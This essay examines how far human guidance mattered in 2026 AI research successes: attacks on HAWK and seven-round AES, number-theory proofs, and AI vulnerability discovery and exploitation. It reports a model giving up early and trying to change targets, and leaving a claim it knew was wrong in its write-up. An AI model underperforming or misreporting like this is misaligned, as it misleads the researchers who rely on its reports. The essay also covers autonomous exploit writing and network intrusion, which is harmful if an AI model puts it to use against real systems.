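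The technical account largely supports Green, but it also shows that the missing step was easy to overlook. Every related attack that Straznickas and Weis know of used complex conjugation, and the specialists who proved that an automorphism would be fatal did not find this one. Being thorough in this case meant trying an alternative that earlier research had passed over. Green himself considers the result very meaningful, because HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard and, in his view, has very likely lost it.

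### How the AES attack works

The second attack also extends published human work, a series of meet-in-the-middle attacks that began in 2008. AES treats its 128-bit block as 16 bytes. In each round, it replaces every byte using a fixed lookup table called the S-box, moves and mixes the bytes, and adds key material.

Suppose an attacker encrypts 256 messages that differ only in one byte, which takes every possible value, and records one byte of the output after four rounds. This gives a list of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 possible lists of that length, but Demirci and Selçuk showed in 2008 that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them. The attacker computes those lists in advance and stores them in a table. To attack seven rounds, the attacker guesses the key bytes needed to strip off the outer rounds, then looks up the resulting list in the table. If it isn't there, the guess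 was wrong.

A table of 2^200 entries is far too large to be practical, so later cryptanalysts shrank it and reduced the guessing. In 2010, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir noticed that one of the unknown key bytes affects only the order of the list. If the table records only how often each value occurs, the attacker doesn't need to guess that byte, which saves a factor of 256. In 2013, Derbez, Fouque and Jean reduced the work to about 2^99 encryptions, for an attacker who can have 2^105 chosen messages encrypted. Their attack still tries about 2^24 combinations of key bytes for each promising pair of messages. One byte near the end of the cipher accounts for a factor of 256 in that number.

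The Möbius Bridge removes the need to guess this last byte. Nasr and Carlini explain in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that the trick from 2010 doesn't work on this byte because it sits behind an S-box and affects the values in the list, not their order. But the S-box has a simple algebraic structure. It takes the reciprocal of a byte, in a special arithmetic with 256 elements, then applies a linear map L and adds a constant.

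Let a be the internal byte for one reference message and a′ the same byte for another message. The attacker can compute v = S(a) ⊕ k and v′ = S(a′) ⊕ k, where S is the S-box, k is the unknown key byte, and ⊕ is exclusive-or, which serves as both addition and subtraction in this arithmetic. Combining the two values cancels both k and the S-box's constant:

v ⊕ v′ = L(1/a ⊕ 1/a′)

The attacker knows L and can undo it. Write d for a ⊕ a′, the difference between the two internal bytes, which the precomputed table contains. Taking the reciprocal then gives a value g:

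g = a²/d ⊕ a

The key byte no longer appears. The attacker's values are the reciprocals of the table's values, multiplied by one unknown number and shifted by another. So the attack needs a fingerprint of the list that stays the same when every value is multiplied or shifted by a constant. Taking differences between the values removes the shift, and taking suitable ratios removes the multiplication. The attacker can then use the fingerprint to look up the list without knowing k.

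### Why the gain is 200 to 800 times

Removing a 256-way guess would make the attack 256 times faster only if each remaining guess took the same amount of work as before. Computing the new fingerprint in the obvious way takes about 500,000 operations per guess, compared with 1,280 table lookups in the 2013 attack, so the new attack would be slightly slower.

The model found several ways to reduce the number of lookups per guess. A precomputed table of powers cuts it to about 1,690, which makes the whole attack about 200 times faster than its predecessor. The number falls to about 390 when the attack also orders the guesses so that successive ones share most of their work, stores intermediate values, and uses a fingerprint that takes less computation. Each guess then takes less work than in the 2013 attack, and the total speedup is a little over 800 times.

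These figures count only table lookups, but a real processor does other work too, so Nasr and Carlini timed the main parts of both attacks on the same machine. The timings imply that the new attack is about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, and about 115 times faster if the older attack also uses the model's optimisations. Part of the improvement therefore comes from better programming unrelated to the bridge.

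The attack also still needs 2^105 chosen messages, more than the number of operations it performs. The main attack is no improvement by the common measure that takes the largest of data, time and memory. A variant that balances the three lowers that maximum by a factor of six or seven, from 2^99 to about 2^96.

Green considers the AES attack much less interesting than the attack on HAWK. He calls it a modest improvement on an attack from 2013, and doubts how real the speedup is when nobody can run the attack. The timings resolve part of that doubt, though they measure only components. He does find the technique interesting. A reader who works in applied cryptography replied by distinguishing how much a result matters in practice from how new its ideas are. The AES attack does almost no damage, but it contains a more original idea than the more damaging HAWK attack, which used familiar ones.

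### Five messages and a billion tokens

The researcher on the AES project built a harness in which Claude could pose and test hypotheses, then asked it to improve on the best attacks. The first runs produced no results because Claude would not engage with the problem. It said it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find", and suggested changing the target to get a different outcome.

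The researcher then sent five messages, which Anthropic quotes with their typing errors:

1. The first said that models tend to think the problem is impossible, so they don't try, and need a good amount of prompting. Claude responded by rewriting the harness to tell its agents to search for genuinely new ideas. They found some for six rounds.
2. The second asked "why not do aes-128 r7?", meaning seven rounds, and added that the point was to beat existing approaches.
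3. A few hours later, Claude was still looking for simple attacks. The researcher replied that it should work like a top researcher and find new ones.
4. The next morning, Claude wanted to switch to another cipher. The researcher refused and asked for something worth publishing.
5. That night, the researcher wrote that the aim was "proper research" and not low-hanging fruit.

Three days later, an agent came up with the idea behind the Möbius Bridge. The model finished the attack after a few more days and a total of a billion tokens (short fragments of text).

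Anthropic's *Mythos Preview's Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) describes the session in which the idea appeared, using a log that Mythos Preview rewrote to make it readable. The agent was told to invent an entirely new family of attacks on six-round AES. Its brief ruled out five existing families as the main approach, including everything that relies on large precomputed tables. Earlier agents had left a record of about 200 attack variants that were no better than published ones, along with a critic's review that listed dead ends.

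The agent considered more than a dozen mathematical objects that one might follow through the cipher, and rejected most of them because they were old ideas in disguise. It settled on the cross-ratio, a quantity from projective geometry that depends on four values:

(a ⊕ c)(b ⊕ d) / ((a ⊕ d)(b ⊕ c))

Adding the same key byte to all four values leaves the cross-ratio unchanged, because the byte cancels in each difference. Taking reciprocals, the part of the S-box that blocks most attacks, also leaves it unchanged, and only the linear part destroys it. The bridge is named after Möbius transformations, the maps that preserve cross-ratios.

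The session failed by the standard in its brief, which required the agent to find structure that lasts for at least four rounds. The cross-ratio gave structure that lasted only two. The agent concluded that no new family of this kind existed, and stopped after about 19 minutes of the 24 hours it had. It also noticed that one claim in its write-up was wrong as stated, but left the claim in because a charitable reader could interpret it differently. Later agents made the idea useful by applying it to a seven-round meet-in-the-middle attack, which belongs to a family the brief had ruled out.

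That history makes it hard to identify a single moment of discovery or to separate the human's design from the model's. The brief shaped the mathematics far more than the five messages did. It listed nine directions to explore, and the first, studying how groups of transformations act on the cipher's state, is close to the agent's final approach. The researcher built the original harness, but Claude rewrote it, and *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) notes that the model could even modify parts of its own agent loop. Anthropic doesn't record whether the researcher or Claude wrote the brief.

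### What the messages supplied

With that gap noted, the division of labour in the two projects looks like this:

| Step | HAWK | Seven-round AES |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier results | Human specialists | Human specialists |
| Choice of target | Not recorded | Researcher, over the model's objections |
| Harness | Researchers | Researcher, then the model |
| Central idea | Model | Model |
| Development of the attack | Model | Model |
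| Checking | Model and researchers | Researchers, with the model running experiments |
| Paper | Researchers, with the model's help | Researchers |

The five messages contain almost no technical knowledge. None mentions the S-box, a type of attack or a paper. The most technical suggestion is to try seven rounds, and the agents' reference table also marked any seven-round attack faster than 2^99 as notable.

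The researcher refused to accept Claude's estimate of how hard the problem was. Claude had reasons to be pessimistic, since AES is the most studied block cipher and nearly every attempt to improve on the records fails. An experienced cryptanalyst might well have agreed with Claude. The researcher's advantage was knowledge of models, and in particular that they tend to give up early. Newer models still do this, as Liu and colleagues found in November when their agents had written off six-round Keccak.

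Whenever the model drifted towards simple attacks or easier ciphers, the researcher's messages also redirected it to a hard target and a publishable result. This mattered to the outcome but took little expertise. A short program that sent similar encouragement every few hours might have worked as well.

*An improved attack on 7-round AES* takes a more traditional view of the roles, concluding that the model was a tool the researchers used because it decided neither to study AES nor to publish. The paper is right about those decisions, and Claude even tried twice to abandon the target. But "tool" poorly describes the rest of the model's role. People who use a tool usually understand the work better than the tool does, whereas Nasr and Carlini, who are not experts in cryptography, needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct. They state that the model developed the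 bridge, the optimisations and the correctness arguments. Specialists did contribute after the discovery, when five of the six researchers behind the 2010 and 2013 attacks commented on an early draft.

Green was amused that the people prompting the model kept telling it to try harder. He had half expected a team of specialists carefully tuning it. He concludes that models can now understand published cryptanalysis, combine it into new attacks and extend it without detailed human guidance.

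That conclusion depends on how far one trusts Anthropic's description of the guidance. Anyone can run the HAWK program and see that it recovers keys, but the claim that people contributed little rests on the word of Anthropic, which makes and sells the model. The two attacks were also the strongest that Anthropic had found by July, so they are a poor guide to how often this way of working succeeds.

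No comparison isolates the effect of the human messages either. The first AES runs produced nothing and the later ones produced an attack, but the harness, the number of rounds and the amount of computing also changed between them. Anthropic reports no run with the improved harness and a billion tokens but no further encouragement. For HAWK, it reports no run without the operator or with a lattice specialist in the operator's place. A specialist might have seen at once that the first agent was wrong to reject the key idea, or might have rejected it too.

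## Does expert guidance make a model's research better?

The HAWK and AES projects don't show whether a specialist would have got more out of the same model. Number theory, the study of whole numbers, offers some evidence, because models produced major results there in the second half of 2026 with very different amounts of human direction. Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, sent a model little more than encouragement. Carlo Pagano, a number theorist, studied a system's finished proof, then generalized its ideas and gave them back to the system. Levent Alpöge, who had hoped since his student days to prove the Riemann hypothesis, chose the approach himself.

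### Encouragement without mathematics

The Riemann zeta function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians have not proved this, but they have proved that at least a certain fraction of those zeros lie on the line, and by the summer of 2026 they had raised that fraction to 41.6%. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

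Sumner, who works at Anthropic, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The copies ran 2,400 commands, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed one another's work. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

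The proof combines existing research. In 1973, Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are distributed along the line, but they worked only if the Riemann hypothesis was true. Other number theorists recently removed that assumption, and Claude combined their work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri that set up a quadratic form. This is a rule that assigns a number to each function in a certain space, much as x² − y² assigns a number to each point in the plane. Zeros on the line give directions in which the form is positive, and zeros off the line give directions in which it is negative.

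Claude then used an inequality for the form's rank, which is the number of independent directions that contribute to the form. In the simplest such inequality, if the form's eigenvalues (its values along its principal directions) add up to S₁ and their squares add up to S₂, the rank is at least S₁²/S₂. Number theorists can therefore learn about how many zeros there are of each type from two totals they know how to compute. According to Anthropic, treating the positive and negative directions together was the step that made the combination work.

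Sumner did not need to know any number theory to get the result. Expert mathematicians joined only after Claude had written it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two mathematicians at Anthropic, then worked through the paper and wrote a shorter version of the proof for specialists. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* describes the result as AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes.

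Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. That is plausible, and it matches what happened in the AES project. But the second attempt also used much more computation than the first, so nobody can say how much the encouragement and the computation each contributed. Sumner's choice of target may also have mattered, since the useful result was a by-product of asking for something the model couldn't do.

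Google's agent system Cogentic, which runs on Gemini 4, had even less human input when it improved a theorem about factoring, the problem whose difficulty protects RSA encryption. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Google's researchers built the system and wrote the first prompt, and that it then produced the proof without further help. In 1992, Lenstra and Pomerance had proved that a certain algorithm factors a number N in an expected time of roughly exp(√(ln N · ln ln N)). Cogentic's bound has the form exp(c · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)), which grows much more slowly once N is large enough. The constant c is so big that the 1992 guarantee is still better for numbers of the size that RSA uses, so the advance is theoretical and doesn't threaten RSA. The result shows that a model can do original work in this area without expert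 steering after the first prompt.

### An expert who learned from the proof

Every whole number factors into primes in only one way. This can fail in quadratic fields, which are larger number systems that include the square root of some integer, and mathematicians measure the failure with a finite object called the class group. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups. One of their predictions is about the elements that give the identity (the element that changes nothing when added) when you add ℓ copies of them together, where ℓ is an odd prime. The identity is always one of these elements, and Cohen and Lenstra predicted that the average number of them, over all quadratic fields with the square root of a negative integer, is exactly 2.

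Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the case ℓ = 3 in 1971, but nobody had proved the next case, ℓ = 5. The best bound, from 2000, allowed the average to grow as fast as the fourth root of X, where X limits the size of the fields. In December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof by Cogentic that the average is 2.

Pagano, of Concordia University and DeepMind, was the only human collaborator. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he took his doctorate under Lenstra, so he would have been well placed to supply the strategy. But according to a Chinese account of the paper, *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (新智元, 2026), Cogentic found it before he did. It first reduced the bound to a power of log X, and then to a constant. The research team then pushed it to aim for the exact value, and it proved that the average is greater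 than 1, and finally that it equals 2. Pagano had absorbed enough of the argument to work out its central idea only after that.

The idea is easy to state. An element x counts if 5x = 0, which is a condition of degree five, and the known tools handle only degree three. Cogentic introduced a second element y and replaced the condition with two relations:

2x = y and 2y = −x

Substituting the first relation into the second gives 4x = −x, or 5x = 0. But each relation involves only three terms, so the geometric methods that work for ℓ = 3 apply to each separately. The hard part was counting the solutions to both at once. For this, Cogentic used ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of moving systems.

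Pagano turned this trick into a general method for any odd prime and gave it back to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem. They also proved that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have a class group whose size is divisible by three, and a second DeepMind system, Aletheia2, improved the bound for ℓ = 7. Pagano's contribution came between one result and several others, which is better evidence that his guidance helped than a general statement that he "guided" the work. But DeepMind didn't report asking the agents to generalise the proof without him, and they might have succeeded.

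Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) gives Pagano a larger role. According to its summary of DeepMind's statement, the system made both the first discovery and the later advances under his guidance. The two accounts are compatible if Pagano only set goals and decided what to attempt next, while the agents did the mathematics. If he also suggested methods during the first proof, the case would look much more like Alpöge's.

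Cogentic's designers also put general knowledge about research into the harness. Several agents look for proofs in parallel, and reviewers treat every step as wrong and every citation as fake until someone shows otherwise. When the reviewers reject a draft, the system keeps any sound intermediate results and records the dead ends. The coordinating agent is not allowed to hold mathematical opinions, so it can't guess the answer or favour a route. This rule presumably stops one bad hunch from misdirecting the whole team, a risk that a human expert with strong opinions would bring back.

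### What Alpöge contributed to the Riemann proof

Three months after the zeta function result, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. His account is the main source on who did what. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps, some in areas outside Alpöge's expertise.

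The starting point was Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement for function fields, which resemble the whole numbers but are built from polynomials. Stepanov constructed a function that vanishes to high order at all the points he wanted to count, meaning that its derivatives are zero there too. A function's degree limits how many zeros of this kind it can have, which gave him a tight limit on the number of points. The method doesn't carry over directly because there is no way to differentiate a whole number.

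Alpöge looked for a substitute for the derivatives. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he used a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The transformations are theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives Claude's suggested length as the square root of X, so a sum over primes up to a million, for example, would need a chain of a thousand lifts. Alpöge said this suggestion in particular would astonish other mathematicians.

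His long preparation included years spent learning whatever tools the problem might need, and he recognised which older proof to imitate. But he has little mastery of the theory behind the later steps, and has said that his own summary of them might make no sense. He and the model therefore each seem to have known something the other lacked or hadn't thought to use, which is when an expert and a model are most likely to complement each other.

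Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Outsiders can't check how much Alpöge did, though. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that he has released neither his prompts nor his computing budget. We can at least read the five messages for the AES attack.

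By coincidence, 2026 also brought an attempt on the hypothesis by a person working without AI, so there are three efforts to compare:

| Attempt | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Masullo, without AI | Almost 12 years | A 940-page draft that needs repairs |
| Claude, with encouragement from Sumner | A day and a half for the second attempt | No proof, but a better bound on the zeros |
| Alpöge and Claude | About six weeks, on Alpöge's timeline | A proof |

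Masullo's draft became public on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians using AI models took about eight hours to find problems in the draft, according to Internazionale's *L’ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026).

The table is consistent with expert and model being complementary, since the pair succeeded where the expert alone and the almost unguided model had not. But the row for Sumner is a poor measure of what a model could do alone in November, because Claude had much less time in August and models improved a great deal in between. A fair test would give the November model Alpöge's computing budget and tell it to prove the hypothesis, with no advice about Stepanov. Anthropic hasn't reported such a run.

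Work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, offers another loose comparison. In September, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of six to ten million dollars, to show that the equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked on the same problem for a year, posted related results on the same day. In November, they posted a stronger result, a proof that a fluid can reach infinite speed without an outside force. The two experts, working with AI, went further than OpenAI's agents had, but they had ten more weeks and could study what OpenAI had published.

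### When expertise misleads

Experts also bring expectations about what is true, and several results in 2026 contradicted them. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) lists two famous conjectures that AI refuted although mathematicians had thought them true. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In July, Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. An expert who had told a model to prove either conjecture would have sent it looking for a proof that doesn't exist. Asking whether the conjecture was true would have been a better instruction, even though it uses less expertise.

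Expectations about difficulty can be just as harmful. In October 2026, Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might together prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. Alpöge and Claude proved it the following month. Specialists had also come to regard the Cohen–Lenstra prediction for ℓ = 5 and above as almost out of reach. Both opinions were reasonable given how long people had tried and failed to solve the problems, but anyone who   relied on them to choose what to work on would have avoided both problems.

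Models learn this pessimism from what people write. Anthropic suggests that Claude's doubts about the zeta function came partly from what its training data said about open problems and the limits of AI. In the most striking remedy so far, a person restarted Liu and colleagues' stalled search on Keccak by telling the model something false.

Published results can mislead an agent even when they are correct. Fluri and colleagues gave agents the paper describing a known attack on the scheme they were trying to break. Even such specific guidance helped unevenly, and on the signature scheme pqsigRM it drew the agent away from an easier attack. A published attack is not necessarily the easiest way to win a particular security game, and an agent that follows the paper may never look for an alternative. A human expert who remembers the paper could give the same bad advice.

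Alpöge suspects that something similar happened in his own project, and that he built some odd choices into the argument that a shorter proof would avoid. Other people at Anthropic, working with Claude, have already cut the computer-checked version from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Much of what they removed was clutter he hadn't cleaned up, so the reduction doesn't show how much his guidance lengthened the proof. He has also said that the widely reported figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke.

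### Goals, methods and corrections

Guidance about goals has the most consistent record. In the AES project, the zeta function work and the Cohen–Lenstra proof, a model reached a better result after people refused to accept its first failure or asked for a stronger theorem. Such guidance takes little expertise when the goal is obvious. Anyone can ask for an exact value once a system has proved that the average is bounded, and Sumner didn't need to know what had gone wrong with the first 650 ideas.

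The record is also biased, because companies announce the projects in which persistence succeeded. Someone who tells a model to keep going on a problem with no reachable solution only spends more money, and such cases rarely become public. The AES researcher refused to let Claude change targets and was right. An expert's ability to tell when a problem really is hopeless could be valuable too, but we can't tell from these projects, since none of them ended with an expert rightly giving up.

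People chose the targets too, sometimes at an expert's suggestion. Fortune (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with proposing the Jacobian conjecture. But that conjecture and most of the year's other targets were famous, so a non-expert could have picked them from a list. Expert choice should matter more among the thousands of lesser-known problems. When DeepMind ran an earlier version of Aletheia on 700 open problems, only 6.5% of its answers were useful, according to The Decoder. Someone who could predict which problems suited the system would have saved a lot of sorting, but it is unknown whether experts can do this.

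Experts should have their greatest advantage over enthusiastic amateurs in giving technical direction, but this kind of guidance has the fewest cases to support it. The best examples are Alpöge's choice of Stepanov's proof and Pagano's general method. Pagel also mentions the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who developed a candidate quantum theory of gravity over months of close work with GPT-6 Astra. Each of these is an anecdote about one person and one project. The pqsigRM evidence comes from a more controlled setting, where the technical advice did harm.

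Results from FirstProof, an early 2026 challenge in which AI systems tried to solve ten research-level mathematics problems, bear on how well people correct a model. DeepMind's Aletheia worked autonomously and used its own filter to decide which answers to submit. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority of the expert assessors judged six of its solutions correct. OpenAI used an internal model, and people evaluated its attempts and selected the best ones. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI first counted six solutions but later lowered the number to five because its answer to the second problem contained a logical flaw.

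The human selectors had missed that flaw, on a problem that Aletheia solved without them. But OpenAI's entry correctly answered two problems that Aletheia did not solve. Together the systems solved eight problems, only three of which both solved, so they differed in what they could do as well as in how much supervision they had. With different models and only ten problems, a gap of one solution is almost no evidence about whether human selection helps. To find that out, a laboratory would have to run one model many times on the same problems with the same budget, and vary only the human involvement: no advice, a general goal, a specific method, or an expert who picks among the answers.

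## What is left for people in finding software vulnerabilities?

Someone who suspects a flaw in a program can often run an attack and see at once whether it works, whereas mathematicians can need months to check a long proof. Such quick feedback suits AI models, because an agent can spend hours trying ideas and moving on from those that fail.

The work has five stages. A security researcher chooses a program to examine, finds a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use), and proves that it matters by writing an exploit, a program that carries out the attack. The program's maintainers then triage the reported flaws, sorting them by whether they are real, new and serious, and finally repair them. Models can now do most of the researcher's part without help. They are less dependable at triage and repair, and many maintainers have more work than before.

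### Finding a flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which Anthropic searched for software flaws with the model that later attacked HAWK and AES. Claude first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then started on the most promising files, each with a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. They read the code, ran the program to test their suspicions, and wrote a report with a demonstration. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. For almost all the flaws, nobody intervened after the first prompt.

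The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. Others are logic errors, such as a login page that lets strangers in without a password. The model also found mistakes in the code of popular cryptography libraries, rather than in the design of the ciphers. When a program's source code was secret, the model first reconstructed it from the compiled program. The oldest flaw had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Searching OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

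A flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, is an example of what earlier methods had missed. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary video never has that many slices, but a malicious file can, and FFmpeg then mistakes an empty entry for a real one. For 16 years, the flaw escaped both people who read the code and people who ran fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. The flaw is not very dangerous, but random testing was unlikely to trigger it, and reading the code with its purpose in mind revealed it.

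Other companies have had similar results. Searchlight Cyber, a security company, reports that its researcher Adam Kues used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a serious flaw in the core of WordPress, the software behind hundreds of millions of websites. The search took about ten hours and $25 of computing. Nobody had found a flaw of that kind in WordPress's core for almost a decade.

Wordfence, which protects WordPress sites and pays researchers for reports of flaws, has tracked how quickly these methods spread. According to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), researchers said they had used AI for 16% of reports in the first full week of tracking, in late 2025, and for about 66% by April. "Used AI" could mean anything from asking a few questions to automating the whole search. Wordfence also has its own system, PRISM, which works without people. Wordfence's later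 *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) reports that PRISM produced 88 published vulnerabilities in 30 days, making it the most productive researcher in the programme.

### Does specialist technique still matter?

Thomas Ptacek, who found and exploited flaws for a living for 15 years, thinks that agents will soon replace most human vulnerability researchers. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), he estimates that researchers have spent 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on huge jigsaw puzzles. For example, people who attacked browsers had to learn how font libraries arrange data in memory, because font code handles input from strangers and gave attackers the control they needed. Few people were willing to learn such details, and those who did aimed at prestigious targets such as browsers. Printers, routers and hospital systems were safer than their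 defenses alone would have made them, because hardly any experts tried to attack them.

Ptacek argues that models remove this shortage of expert attention. A leading model has already absorbed every documented type of flaw and vast amounts of source code. To find a new flaw, it has to match the known types against a program and work out whether an attacker's input can reach the weak point. This search has a clear test of success, and agents don't get bored. The person running them no longer needs to know about fonts, or even to choose a target carefully, since they can feasibly target everything. Ptacek had expected security agents to need many specialist analysis tools, but changed his mind after Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic told him about a short script that repeated the same prompt for every file.

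The experienced researchers Ptacek consulted agreed with the direction of his forecast but not all of it. One thought layers of defence would keep exploits difficult, and that people who could combine models with formal methods would keep an advantage. Another said agents were producing variations on well-documented themes, whereas experts also have techniques nobody has written down. Ptacek accepts that this leaves room for people at the very top of the field, but he doesn't think it saves many jobs, because his own most important findings tended to be boring.

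In July, Josh Aas (2026) of the Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit, wrote that human researchers would probably not be more effective than models at reducing the number of flaws in a program. He bases this on experience, not on a trial comparing people and models on the same code.

Eddie Zhang tested whether AI models could find a flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. The flaw had not yet been published, so the models could not have read about it. Almost every model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file, but leading models found it only some of the time. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, reports that an autonomous agent called Strix missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A model on local hardware found it every time with a simple harness that went through the code file by file.

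So the agent failed because it never looked in the right place, and a plain loop over the files fixed that. Anthropic's harness contains much the same loop. Knowing that an agent left to itself will skip files takes some judgement but no knowledge of this type of flaw, which is roughly what Ptacek predicted. The flaw was also minor. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12194* (2026), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 2.3 out of 10 and notes that the affected feature is off by default. Zhang's test predates GPT-6 Astra, and a current agent might well find the flaw.

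SRLabs, a security consultancy, makes a stronger case for human preparation, arguing that a good harness matters more than differences between models. Its staff divided a review into six narrow tasks with exact instructions, and Gemma4, a small open model, found three real flaws that much larger models had missed. Gemma4 returned incomplete results when given one broad prompt instead.

Detailed instructions can also do harm. The web security researcher James Kettle tested which parts of his research process AI could improve. According to PentesterLab, he noticed that giving a model more context could make it less creative, because it stuck to the techniques it had just read about. The published attack on pqsigRM misled an agent in the same way.

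People still often decide where to look, at least in paid work. Testers told The Stack that language models had found a flaw in vCenter, which companies use to manage virtual machines, almost on their own. But before starting, the testers had judged that ordinary scanning would find nothing and decided to take the software apart instead. They based that decision on their knowledge of the client and the time they had.

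### From a flaw to a working attack

Until early 2026, models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues measured the change using flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 and got partway to an exploit in 29 more attempts. These figures count successful attempts, not separate flaws. The test also left out the sandbox that normally confines an attacker who breaks into one browser process, which an attack on a real user would have to get past.

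In one case, human guidance became unnecessary within a single generation of models. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an exploit that gives a stranger complete control of a server, with no human help after the initial request. An independent company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it. Carlini and colleagues also report that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

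The model had limits in April. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them remotely. It did write exploits that let an ordinary user take over a Linux machine. For some browser flaws, Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to turn a basic exploit into a more damaging one. These limits support the researcher who told Ptacek that defences would keep exploitation hard.

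A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December suggests that newer models have weakened that objection. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The agents had to gain control of the part that held the company's research, and AISI gave them no other guidance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs, and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs:

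| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Earlier in the year, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier AISI network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

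The conditions favoured the attackers. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they had no passwords. OpenAI's usual safeguards and one of Windows' own protections were off. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. It was also small, had no real users and did not rely on cloud services, unlike most company networks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

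AISI tested the models alone, which is the most important condition for judging what people contribute. It noted that a person steering the agent might improve the results, but did not measure this. Every completed run succeeded, so a human helper could only have made the attack faster or cheaper.

The agents also invented techniques during the test, building their own tools and designing experiments to see how the protected services behaved. AISI had not seen this on its earlier networks. The models were doing more than applying textbook methods, though nobody can say whether their techniques match the unwritten ones that experts keep to themselves. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

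### What the curl maintainers found

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, and its developers estimate that it has about thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed accounts of what happens when AI reports arrive. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he describes a scan that someone with access to Mythos ran for him in May. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing.

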